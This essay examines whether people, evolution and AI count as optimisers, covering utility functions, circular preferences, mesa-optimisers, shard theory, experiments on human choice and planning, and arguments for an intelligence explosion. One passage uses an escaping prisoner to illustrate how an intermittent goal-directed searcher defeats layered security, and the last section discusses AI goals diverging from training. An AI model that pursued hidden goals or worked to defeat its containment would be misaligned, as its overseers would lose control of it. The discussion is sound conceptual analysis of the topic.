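In that essay, Yudkowsky pictured an optimisation process as sensory information coming in and motor instructions going out, with a model in between that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. Roko, who had earlier proposed the term "vari-optimization", objected that his own mind doesn't work like this. He had also seen no evidence that minds that can modify themselves tend to become utility maximisers, and he didn't think the simplicity of a formalism was a reason to build such a mind.

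Shane Legg replied that he hoped Roko's mind did try to direct the future towards outcomes Roko preferred. Roko agreed that it did, but said that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future, while only some have a utility function and always choose whatever maximises its expected value.

Suppose a woman in Leeds has to get to a wedding in London. If her train doesn't run, she takes a coach, and if the coach is full, she borrows a car. She is certainly steering towards an outcome, but that doesn't mean a single function in her head weighs the wedding against her savings, her sleep and her sister's good opinion, or that she consults it whenever she makes a choice. Yudkowsky's original definition requires a ranking of outcomes and reliable success in reaching high-ranking ones. The description in *My Naturalistic Awakening* requires much more, and Roko rejected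 that more demanding description.

Yudkowsky conceded the point, replying that not all minds are good optimisers and that "humans in particular are hacks". He thought it should be obvious from his other writing that he didn't regard people as expected-utility maximisers. He and Roko therefore agreed about people but still disagreed about how to build an AI.

Another commenter gave a reason to think that no real mind could be a perfect maximiser. Deciding how long to think about a problem takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. A mind with limited time must eventually use a rule of thumb.

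### A program that never settles

A commenter called Richard couldn't imagine a mind that wasn't a utility maximiser, and asked Roko for an example. He thought people do have a utility function, but one too complicated for anyone to describe completely.

Roko answered with a toy universe with only two states, A and B. One program puts the universe into state A, then into state B, and repeats this for ever. He contrasted it with a program that chooses A and stops, which maximises a utility function worth 1 in state A and 0 in state B.

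No such function explains the alternating program. If A and B differ in value, the program makes things worse every time it moves to the less valuable one. If they are worth the same, the program does maximise utility, but so would any other sequence of moves.

Legg suggested a function that gives 1 to the whole alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Another commenter wrote a version that awards points as the sequence goes along. It gives a point for being in B at the first moment, which is before the program's first move, then for A at the second, B at the third and so on. If the universe starts in B, the program gets all six points available in the first six moments, whereas staying in B throughout would earn three.

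Roko replied that he had meant functions of the state of the universe at one moment, not of its whole history. If histories are allowed, every agent is trivially a utility maximiser, because there is always a function that gives the highest score to whatever the agent did. Over 20 steps, the toy universe has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. If an agent strictly prefers one state to the other and can choose freely between them, it will choose A every time or B every time, so only two histories are possible. If it may prefer any history, all 1,048,576 are possible, and calling it a utility maximiser rules out none of them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about real agents and credits it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah.

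A commenter called Carl asked who had ever defended the version that uses single states. Pleasure takes time, so even someone who cared only about pleasure wouldn't value a snapshot of the universe. Roko admitted that he should perhaps have checked the literature, and Legg said that any textbook on reinforcement learning defines utility over histories.

Carl was right that people care about more than the state of the world at a single moment. Someone who walks round a park and comes home hasn't wasted her time just because she ended where she began. But this is a problem for Richard's claim. People probably don't have a utility function that depends only on single states, and if the function can depend on histories without restriction, stones have one as well as people.

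The distinction between the two kinds of function also depends on what a state includes. Under the commenter's scoring rule, B scores higher at some moments and A at others. If the universe contained a clock, and the state included the time on it, the rule would be an ordinary function of states. Similarly, we can often make a person's choices look consistent by adding more of the circumstances to the description of what they chose.

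The program and the traveller are easier to tell apart when something gets in their way. If the mechanism that moves the universe into state B breaks, the program will keep sending it the same instruction, and the universe will stay in A. If the traveller's train doesn't run, she finds a coach. Although some utility function fits each of them perfectly, only the traveller meets Yudkowsky's requirement of reaching the target from a range of starting conditions.

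### Preferences that go in circles

Lara Foster, a commenter on *Optimization*, thought that people often have circular preferences too. She suspected that schoolgirls choosing a boyfriend might prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky, and Micky to Billy. By the rule Yudkowsky applied to genes that beat one another in a circle, the girls wouldn't be optimising. Foster worried about what would happen if an AI tried to infer what people want from choices like these.

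When another commenter wanted a more concrete example, she described a man who lives from day to day on the street. He thinks he would be better off with a secure life, so he gets a job. The work is tiring, but he expects to be happier once he has some money. When he has it, he is bored and decides he preferred the street.

In reply, Nick Tarleton pointed out that the man makes these judgements at different times, when he is more or less tired and has more or less money. Another commenter, Zubon, thought the man had been wrong about how much he would enjoy security. On this account, the man put up with the worst option to reach what he thought was the best, found that it wasn't, and went back. It would be a loop only if he then got another job for the same reason.

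But these replies don't deal with preferences that form a circle at a single moment. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats, and ranks them like this:

| | Rent | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Flat B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Flat C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If she prefers whichever flat is better in two of the three respects, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She hasn't learned anything or changed her circumstances between comparisons. If she would pay £10 for each improvement, a letting agent could move her from A to C, then to B, and then back to A, leaving her £30 poorer.

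Philosophers call this a money pump, and often treat it as proof that circular preferences are irrational. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replies that an airline could also claim to have money-pumped its passengers, who wouldn't be worried. Someone who pays to fly to Rome and back ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip. This is a fair defence of the passenger, but it is less convincing for the woman with the flats unless she values the moves themselves.

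Even with circular preferences among these three flats, she can still choose well overall. Suppose there are 30 flats on the market and she prefers each of the three to all the others. If she had a consistent favourite and got it, she would score about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30) by Yudkowsky's measure. If she ends up in any of the three, she has still reached the top tenth of the market, which scores about 3.3 bits. A cycle therefore shows only that a person isn't optimising among the options in it.

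Preferences can also have gaps. A student may be unable to rank a career in medicine against a career in music, and still be unable to if the doctor's salary rises by £100 a year. No utility function describes her preferences, because it would have to score the two original careers equally, and the extra £100 would then make her prefer medicine. AI safety writers have often claimed that anyone whose preferences fit no utility function is liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that nobody has proved this. The student can avoid such strategies by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Yudkowsky's formula is still hard to apply to her, because it requires counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one she gets, and she cannot rank some outcomes against that one.

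### Aiming at something other than fitness

People use contraception, and many choose to have no children. It may seem that they can't be optimisers, because they are so bad at maximising reproduction, which evolution selected for. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. In their account, selection can only leave an individual with dispositions that worked for its ancestors, and can't adjust its behaviour to suit a particular situation.

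Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses taste as an example of this. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and important, so people who liked them did well. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but people's taste buds haven't changed, and ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds maximised fitness, people who got too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

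The idea that people maximise fitness, but with expectations suited to their ancestors' world, is a reasonable explanation for a taste for ice cream. But if it also explains why a healthy man carefully avoids having children all his life, it could explain anything he did, just as a utility function over histories could.

So people don't aim at fitness, but they can still aim at something else, because one of the adaptations they execute is an ability to plan. Similarly, a chess computer only executes instructions, but those instructions make it search for a winning move. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how evolution at first gave animals fixed responses, such as growing towards light, and later gave them drives, such as hunger, that they had to work out how to satisfy. For example, evolution gave people hunger, but a person works out for themselves that they can satisfy it by opening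 the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

Hubinger and colleagues relied on this difference when they compared mesa-optimisers to human brains. Most organisms, including plants, only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. They wrote that human brains also run algorithms that pursue goals, which lets people do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

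### Whether people search

The definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett doubted that people have either in the right form. He argued that humans are clearly not mesa-optimisers by this definition, although they are supposed to be the standard example.

Barnett thought that people usually consider at most three or four options before they act, so most of the selection happens before any comparison, when habits and rules of thumb suggest those few. Measured in Yudkowsky's bits, the difference could be large. Suppose someone could give any of a million replies to a question. If habit narrows these to four, it contributes about 18 bits, and choosing the best of the four contributes only 2. Barnett also saw little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few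 options using an explicit objective function.

One commenter answered that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their aim. Barnett accepted that someone who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet, then picks the cheapest, is optimising explicitly. He allowed that terrorist organisations might do this too, but he was thinking of more typical human activities, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and doing a job.

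The same commenter suggested that the objective might be in the connections between neurons, and asked why that shouldn't count. Barnett replied that an objective is explicit only if it is easy to extract, and predicted that getting a coherent reward function out of a human brain would be very difficult. At least some human objectives meet this demanding standard. A woman trying to get out of debt can say exactly what she is trying to do, even if nobody can find an objective that covers her whole life.

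Another commenter asked Barnett to imagine designing a prison for three inmates. Alice thinks about escaping all the time, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only if it helps her escape. Carol would walk through an open door, but spends her days reading, working and socialising. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends half an hour, spread through the day, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half an hour before bed thinking hard about how to escape.

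Bob resembles Carol in about 96% of what he does, so a psychologist would find them much alike, but a prison architect would not. If a prison has five layers of security that fail independently, and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all five fail at once is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. That calculation doesn't hold for Bob, because he looks for a way to make all the layers fail together. He is probably almost as certain as Alice to find one, though he will take longer.

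The example counters Barnett's claim that humans are not mesa-optimisers, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a system to search all the time. Bob meets the definition during his half hour before bed, if his wish to be outside counts as an objective. The example doesn't address Barnett's separate point that modelling people as optimisers would often be misleading. A warden who assumed that everything Bob did was part of an escape plan would misunderstand his friendships and his taste in books.

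A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper was sympathetic to Barnett in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers. The important claim, to them, was that an agent's goals can differ from the standard used to select it. Humans are a good example of that whether or not they search, since evolution selected them for fitness but they want other things.

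### Many drives in one head

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, tries to explain what those other things are. It replaces the single objective with many learned drives, or shards, which become active in different circumstances. The brain has innate circuits that respond to simple rewards such as sugar. When a reward arrives, the brain strengthens whatever activity led to it. A toddler who tastes juice and likes it becomes more likely to reach for juice when they see it again. Once the child has learned to plan, the same drive can lead them to go to the kitchen for juice. Other rewards produce drives for company, play or approval. An adult's actions then depend on which drives the situation has activated and how strong they are.

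On this theory, a person is somewhat like Roko's program, in which being in one state triggers a move to the other. A man might be careful with money at his desk but not in the pub. Each drive steers quite well while it is active, but one can undo what another has done. We could write down a utility function for him by including his location in the outcomes, much as including a clock made one possible for Roko's program. But the function would amount to a list of his drives and the places where they operate.

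The theory is a hypothesis about how the brain learns, and one argument for it is questionable. Pope and Turner thought that genes could hardly specify a desire for something as complicated as a happy family, because each brain has to learn the concept for itself and genes can't encode where in the brain it will end up. But genes also build eyes, through a process so complicated that nobody could predict the result from the DNA. If we can't see how genes could produce a particular desire, that is only weak evidence that they can't. The more general picture, of several drives that share one ability to plan, doesn't depend on this argument, and it fits Bob well.

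### One mind or a whole civilisation

A person may contain many drives, and most of the impressive things humans make are the work of many people. This shared work is partly why Yudkowsky preferred the term "process" to "optimizer", and he used a nuclear power plant as his example.

The reader who had prompted this remark asked him to imagine two people with the same genes, one growing up in the early 1900s and the other today. The second could achieve radically different things because of other people's discoveries. Another reader, Ben Jones, asked whether there was a standard way to decide if a wagon in 1850 took more optimisation to build than a car in 1950, but nobody gave him one.

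By Yudkowsky's measure, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ possible designs for a pump, a textbook describes 1,024 good ones, and an engineer picks the best of these. She scores 10 bits compared with a random choice from the textbook and 60 compared with a random choice from all possible designs, but 50 of those 60 come from the work of the people who wrote the textbook.

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to credit both culture and the brain for what humans can build. When a cat dies, everything it learned is lost, whereas people pass on skills through speech and writing, so each generation can build more complicated things than the last. People today have much the same brains as the first farmers, which suggests that culture is responsible for most of the difference between a plough and a power plant. But Yudkowsky also thought that people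 take the brain's contribution for granted. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little, because they don't have human brains. Since neither brains nor culture would get far alone, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them.

One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* went further and counted science and the collective activity that produces languages as optimisation processes. English works well, though nobody designed it. But it is harder to say what a whole civilisation prefers than what a person does, because a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. For example, three friends looking for a flat together might each care about only one thing, the first about rent, the second about size and the third about quiet. Each ranks the three flats in the table consistently, but if they vote on each pair, A beats B,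 B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described majorities of this kind in the eighteenth century.

Yudkowsky's definition fits a person or a group best when applied to one project at a time, for as long as the project's aim stays the same. A society that can't rank its options consistently can still build a power plant, because the people working on it agree about what the plant has to do. Similarly, Bob's plans for escape are consistent even if his life as a whole is not.

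## What experiments on human choice and planning show

Whether humans count as optimisers depends partly on two questions that psychologists and economists have studied by experiment: whether people choose as if they had one stable preference ranking, and whether they search through options in their heads. Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking, and the 2019 definition of an optimiser requires a search. Describing someone by their goals also works best if those goals stay the same from one choice to the next.

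### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce circular preferences in a laboratory. The psychologist Amos Tversky offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from this list:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
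| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each gamble's chance of paying only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some students to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But e was visibly more likely to pay than a, so the same students would prefer e to a.

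Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each made every comparison 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. If a preference is whatever someone chooses more than half the time, six of the eight had circular preferences, and five of those results were statistically significant by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, another student described the rule accurately. When Tversky asked whether it could lead to circles, the student didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

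Tversky got similar results when he asked students to choose between imaginary college applicants. He again kept only those who seemed prone to circular choices, 15 out of 36. When one of them was shown his own circular choices, he said he must have made a mistake.

Tversky tested whether he could reliably produce circular choices, not how common they are. The gambles also gave students little reason to be careful, since the best was worth on average only 37 cents more than the worst. When he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, only 6 of a new group of 36 students passed the screening test for circular choices, compared with 13 for the original gambles.

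Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that even the circles he found don't show that anyone had circular preferences. They imagined an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places is consistent each day, but it changes because she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over a term, she might choose the first place over the second two thirds of the time, the second over the third two thirds of the time, and the third over the first two thirds of the time. The same effect appeared in the vote among three friends looking for a flat, but here the three rankings belong to one person on different days.

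If someone's choices come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings, how often they choose one option over another must stay within certain limits. A consistent ranking that puts a above c and c above e must also put a above e. Tversky's first student chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so at least 30% of that student's rankings would have put a above c and c above e. The student would then have chosen a over e at least about six times in 20, but did so three times.

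A shortfall of that size could easily be luck. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together and found that only one of the eight students broke them to a statistically significant degree. Iverson and Falmagne had found in 1985 that, with the correct statistical test, only one of the results was significant even by Tversky's own criterion.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students in Illinois, without screening them. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 comparisons of every pair of gambles within each of three sets. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, one had gambles that were all worth the same on average, and one had prizes such as paperback books and film rentals. One student broke the limits significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with non-cash prizes. The test was fairly sensitive, since it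 detected about 77% of simulated violations.

This is good evidence that circular preferences at a single moment are rare, but it doesn't show that people have one stable ranking. The mixture can contain any rankings in any proportions, so even someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass the test. Birnbaum noted in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that the analysis assumes people draw a ranking at random each time they choose. If they do, Yudkowsky's formula could score each choice separately, but there would be no single target for all of them.

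Tversky's explanation also has the advantage that all the circles he found went in the direction he had predicted, whereas a mixture of rankings could produce circles in either direction. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis reviewed six repetitions of his gambling experiment using a model based on his theory, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. They found that the model fitted most people's choices very well, and that many people's majority choices formed circles, as it predicted. But changing rankings can also make majority choices circular, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

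### One ranking for 25 choices

A more direct test is whether a single ranking can account for everything someone chooses. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested this online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between a blue account and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer later picked one round and one of its two accounts at random, and people earned 25 cents for each point they had put in that account.

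To see how their consistency score works, suppose a woman has a budget of 100 in each of two rounds. In round 1, a blue point costs 1 and a red point costs 2. In round 2, the prices are swapped.

| | Blue points | Red points | Cost in round 1 | Cost in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice in round 1 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Her choice in round 2 | 45 | 10 | 65 | 100 |

In round 1, she chose the first combination, although she could have bought the second for 65 and spent the remaining 35 on extra points. So she seems to prefer the first. But in round 2, she chose the second, although she could have bought the first and had 20 left over. If she prefers more points to fewer, no single ranking can explain both choices.

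The score is the fraction of each budget that remains when all budgets are shrunk by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradiction. If the budgets were just under 80, she could not have afforded the first combination in round 2, so choosing the second would not conflict with her earlier choice. Her score is therefore 0.80, while someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. According to the online appendix by Choi and colleagues, simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. About 23% of the participants had no contradictions, and 45% scored above 0.95, which the economist Hal Varian had suggested as a threshold for counting someone as a utility maximiser. There is no natural place to draw this line. In an earlier version of the experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though its 50 rounds gave them more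 opportunities to contradict themselves.

If optimising is a matter of the best description, a high score is some evidence that a person optimises, but it is not enough. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that any set of choices without contradictions fits some utility function, but that function may need a separate piece for each choice, which would make it as long to state as the choices themselves. However, Choi and colleagues report that a simple kind of preference, which gives special weight to having equal points in both accounts, explains many people's choices well. Equal points guarantee the same payment whichever account the computer picks. So a short description of what these people wanted predicts a good deal of what they did.

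People can choose consistently while pursuing a strange goal. Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score because they act as if only blue points mattered. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so this person could get more by switching to red when blue points are expensive. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with blue and red swapped, and recalculated the scores. The average fell to 0.733. On Yudkowsky's definition, the person who buys only blue points is optimising perfectly well, but an observer who assumed they wanted money would underestimate how well they optimise.

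Households tended to have 15% to 19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, after allowing for income, education and several other characteristics. This suggests that consistency in choices about points is related to consistency in larger decisions. But it is only a correlation, and it was weaker when Choi and colleagues used a different measure of consistency, devised by Varian.

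### Looking ahead in a board game

Neither the gambling nor the budget experiments show how people arrive at their choices, since a person could follow a consistent rule without comparing any options. To study planning, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 36 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can work through them all, but it is simple enough to model.

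Their model of a player works as follows:

1. It estimates how good a position is by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and giving each pattern a weight.
2. It considers possible moves and discards the ones that look bad.
3. It takes the most promising line of play so far, adds the opponent's possible replies, and updates its estimates.
4. It repeats this many times, then plays the move that looks best.

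The model also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted person might.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to 40 people who played against one another. It predicted 40.8% of their moves in games not used for the fitting, far better than chance. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the search was essential for good predictions. People also took longer to move in positions where the model searched more, and in a separate experiment, ten players tended to look at the squares the model was evaluating.

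This is good evidence for the kind of internal search that the 2019 definition requires. The model's formula for scoring each position is also something like an explicit objective. But the evidence is less direct than for the network that plays Sokoban. Researchers changed that network's internal plans and saw it take a different route, whereas they inferred people's plans from moves, timing and eye movements. People might use a different method that produces similar results.

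Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested whether better players search further. Thirty people played for five sessions, and their estimated planning depth, meaning the length of the line of play that the model considered best for both sides, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings on the Elo scale used in chess rose by about 90 points, enough to expect a score of about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. On the view that optimising means hitting a small target, both kinds of improvement count equally, but only deeper planning involves more search.

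Planning depth also rose among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a mobile app, so the result isn't limited to the laboratory. The depth is less certain than the trend. The model's estimate that people look four to six moves ahead is higher than earlier studies found and higher than players report, and it falls if the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With 20 seconds, they planned about 0.6 of a move further ahead than with 5, but didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

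Psychologists have long debated whether experts mainly look further ahead or mainly recognise patterns, and *Searching for answers* (2023) reviews that debate in light of these results. Looking ahead and recognising patterns seem to work together. Better players were also better at remembering the patterns that matter, which may let them evaluate each position faster and so look at more of them. This partly supports Barnett's suspicion that most of the selection happens before people compare anything. Players do compare lines of play, but they use learned patterns to choose which lines to compare.

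### Planning and repeating what paid off

People don't always plan when they could. The best-known experiment on this is the two-step task, which 17 people did in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). Each round begins with a choice between two symbols. One symbol leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances change slowly, so people have to keep learning.

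Suppose a man picks the symbol that leads to green 70% of the time, happens to get yellow, and wins. If he repeats choices that won, he will pick the same symbol again. If he plans, he will realise that the other symbol is more likely to lead back to yellow. He might now think that yellow gives him a 60% chance of winning and green only 50%. The symbol he picked then gives him a 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% chance of winning, and the other gives him 57%.

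The 17 people used both strategies over about 200 rounds each. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, but their choice also depended on whether the win had followed a usual or an unusual screen. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixes the two strategies. For the median person, it gave 61% of the weight to repeating rewarded choices and 39% to planning, although the proportions varied a good deal between people.

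The planning part is a very small search, with only two options to compare at the start. The repeating part is like the simple learning agent that Skalse described, which looks up how well each action has worked. Only the planning part counts as optimisation under the 2019 definition. The difference matters less under definitions based on results, because someone who repeats what works also tends to win more often and eventually adapts when the chances change.

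Brain scans from the same experiment are evidence against a clean division between planning and habit within a person. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with learning from reward, to reflect only which choices had been rewarded before. It also reflected planning, and did so more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning.

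Many researchers have since used versions of this task, and some have questioned what it measures:

- **Habits can look like plans.** Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that strategies without any planning can produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of it. Small changes to the task can make this possible.
- **Plans can look like habits.** *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) argues that the two are arranged in a hierarchy. If someone deliberately chooses a whole sequence, such as "left, then right", and repeats it because it worked, their first choice will look habitual.
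- **Planning may not be worth the effort.** *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and also uses data from a version with a larger payoff for doing so.
- **Individual scores may be unreliable.** Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tested how stable people's scores are, and added reaction times to the analysis to improve them.

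The 39% figure depends on the task, the reward for planning and the strategies that the formula allows for, so it does not measure how much of human behaviour is planned. The finding that people mix different ways of choosing is more reliable than any estimate of the proportions.

### Goals supplied by the experimenter

The board game and the two-step task both gave people a goal. The rules of the game defined winning, and the two-step task offered money. These experiments show that people can search for ways to reach a given goal, but they can't show where people's own goals come from or whether a single objective underlies them all.

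The budget experiment let people express their own preferences, but only about points. A woman with a perfect score ranked some combinations of blue and red points consistently during one online session. She might still be unable to rank a career against having children, or might rank them differently every few years. To test whether she has one objective covering her whole life, researchers would have to follow her for decades through choices between very different things, such as money and sleep or work and friends. Even then, they could explain many apparent reversals by changes in her circumstances or knowledge, as Foster's readers did with the man who gave up his job and went back to the street.

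The experiments also can't show how often people plan when nobody has set them a problem. Bob, the prisoner who spends an hour a day on his escape, would probably do well at four-in-a-row, but so might Carol, who never thinks about escaping. Barnett's doubts were about everyday activities, which none of these experiments observed.

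## What the shared category has been used to argue about AI

Putting natural selection, people and AI in one category lets writers use what they know about the first two as evidence about AI. Yudkowsky and others have drawn two main conclusions from this evidence. One is that an AI that can improve itself might become far more capable in a very short time. The other is that an AI trained for one purpose may end up pursuing something else, just as selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception.

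### The argument for sudden growth

Yudkowsky set out the growth argument in June 2008, in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He separated whatever does the optimising from the things it produces. Before there were people, the products were organisms such as dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the process consisted of little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. A cat is far more complicated than the process that made it. His argument then runs as follows:

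1. Natural selection improved organisms, but organisms almost never improved natural selection. Cells, DNA and sex are rare exceptions.
2. People improved their tools and knowledge, but not the brain that produced them. Writing and science help people think, but they leave the brain's structure alone.
3. Progress sped up anyway, because each invention makes others possible. But the optimiser behind it kept working at a roughly constant rate.
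4. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the optimiser too, and a better optimiser would find the next improvement sooner.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this briefly that June and at length from November, and later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, Yudkowsky compares ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. At a metre a minute, the labourer takes 990 minutes to get from the 10-metre mark to the 1,000-metre mark. Now suppose the wheelbarrow's speed per minute is always a tenth of its distance from the start. It leaves the 10-metre mark at the same speed as before, but reaches the 1,000-metre mark in 46 minutes.

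Yudkowsky didn't expect every self-improving program to take off. An optimising compiler, for example, translates programs into machine code that runs faster. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler, but one that makes the same translations as before, so repeating this gains nothing. He thought that an AI below some threshold of ability would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and that one above the threshold would improve extremely quickly.

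Some people objected that each small improvement might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. Yudkowsky answered that selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. This is some evidence that improvements did not run out on the way to the human brain. But it is weak evidence about how many remain beyond it, and the argument depends on dividing the path into equal steps, which nobody has a scale to measure. Yudkowsky called the argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

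### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains optimisation power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter through effort. So Bostrom's "optimisation power" is the combined work of the project's programmers, the rest of the world and the AI itself, not Yudkowsky's score in bits.

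At first, people do nearly all of this work. Bostrom calls the point at which the AI starts to do most of it the crossover. After that, any gain in intelligence also adds to the effort going into the next gain. What happens next depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work, its optimisation power equals its intelligence *I*, and *I* starts at 1:

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Intelligence after *t* years | After 10 years | Time to reach 100 |
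|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | *I* | e^*t* | About 22,000 | 4.6 years |
| Proportional to intelligence (*I*) | 1 | 1 + *t* | 11 | 99 years |
| Proportional to its square (*I*²) | 1/*I* | √(1 + 2*t*) | 4.6 | About 5,000 years |

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the AI's growing power, and growth is linear. If it rises with the square of intelligence, the growth rate is inversely proportional to intelligence, so intelligence grows like the square root of time. The AI does all its own research in all three cases, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

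Recalcitrance could also fall. Bostrom imagines a system whose intelligence doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort. Each unit of effort must then achieve more over time, so recalcitrance is falling as intelligence rises. If this continues after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months. He suggests that recalcitrance might fall if, for example, an AI that had just learned to read well absorbed a whole library within weeks, or if its owners bought more computers. He also expects recalcitrance to rise again once the easiest improvements are gone.

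*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses the first two cases in the table to argue against an intelligence explosion. Benthall is wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but right that the argument depends on it. To find out whether it rises, he looks at prediction, which many other abilities require. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and the hardware limits speed. A system also has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data. Benthall concludes that an AI can't get far by rewriting its software, and would need new hardware and data from outside.

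These limits are real but may be far above human ability. Hardware limits don't stop a chess program on an ordinary laptop from beating every human player. An AI might also be able to buy hardware and collect data. Benthall accepts that how hard this is depends on the AI's surroundings, so his analysis of prediction can't show that an explosion is unlikely.

Benthall also complains that Bostrom provides no units for any of the three quantities. The choice of units can determine whether recalcitrance appears to rise or stay constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each year. Suppose optimisation power is proportional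 to ability. If ability is measured by odds, the program improves exponentially and its recalcitrance is constant. If ability is measured by Elo, its recalcitrance rises in proportion to its ability. Yudkowsky's bits are also logarithms, so switching to them would change the shape of the curve in the same way.

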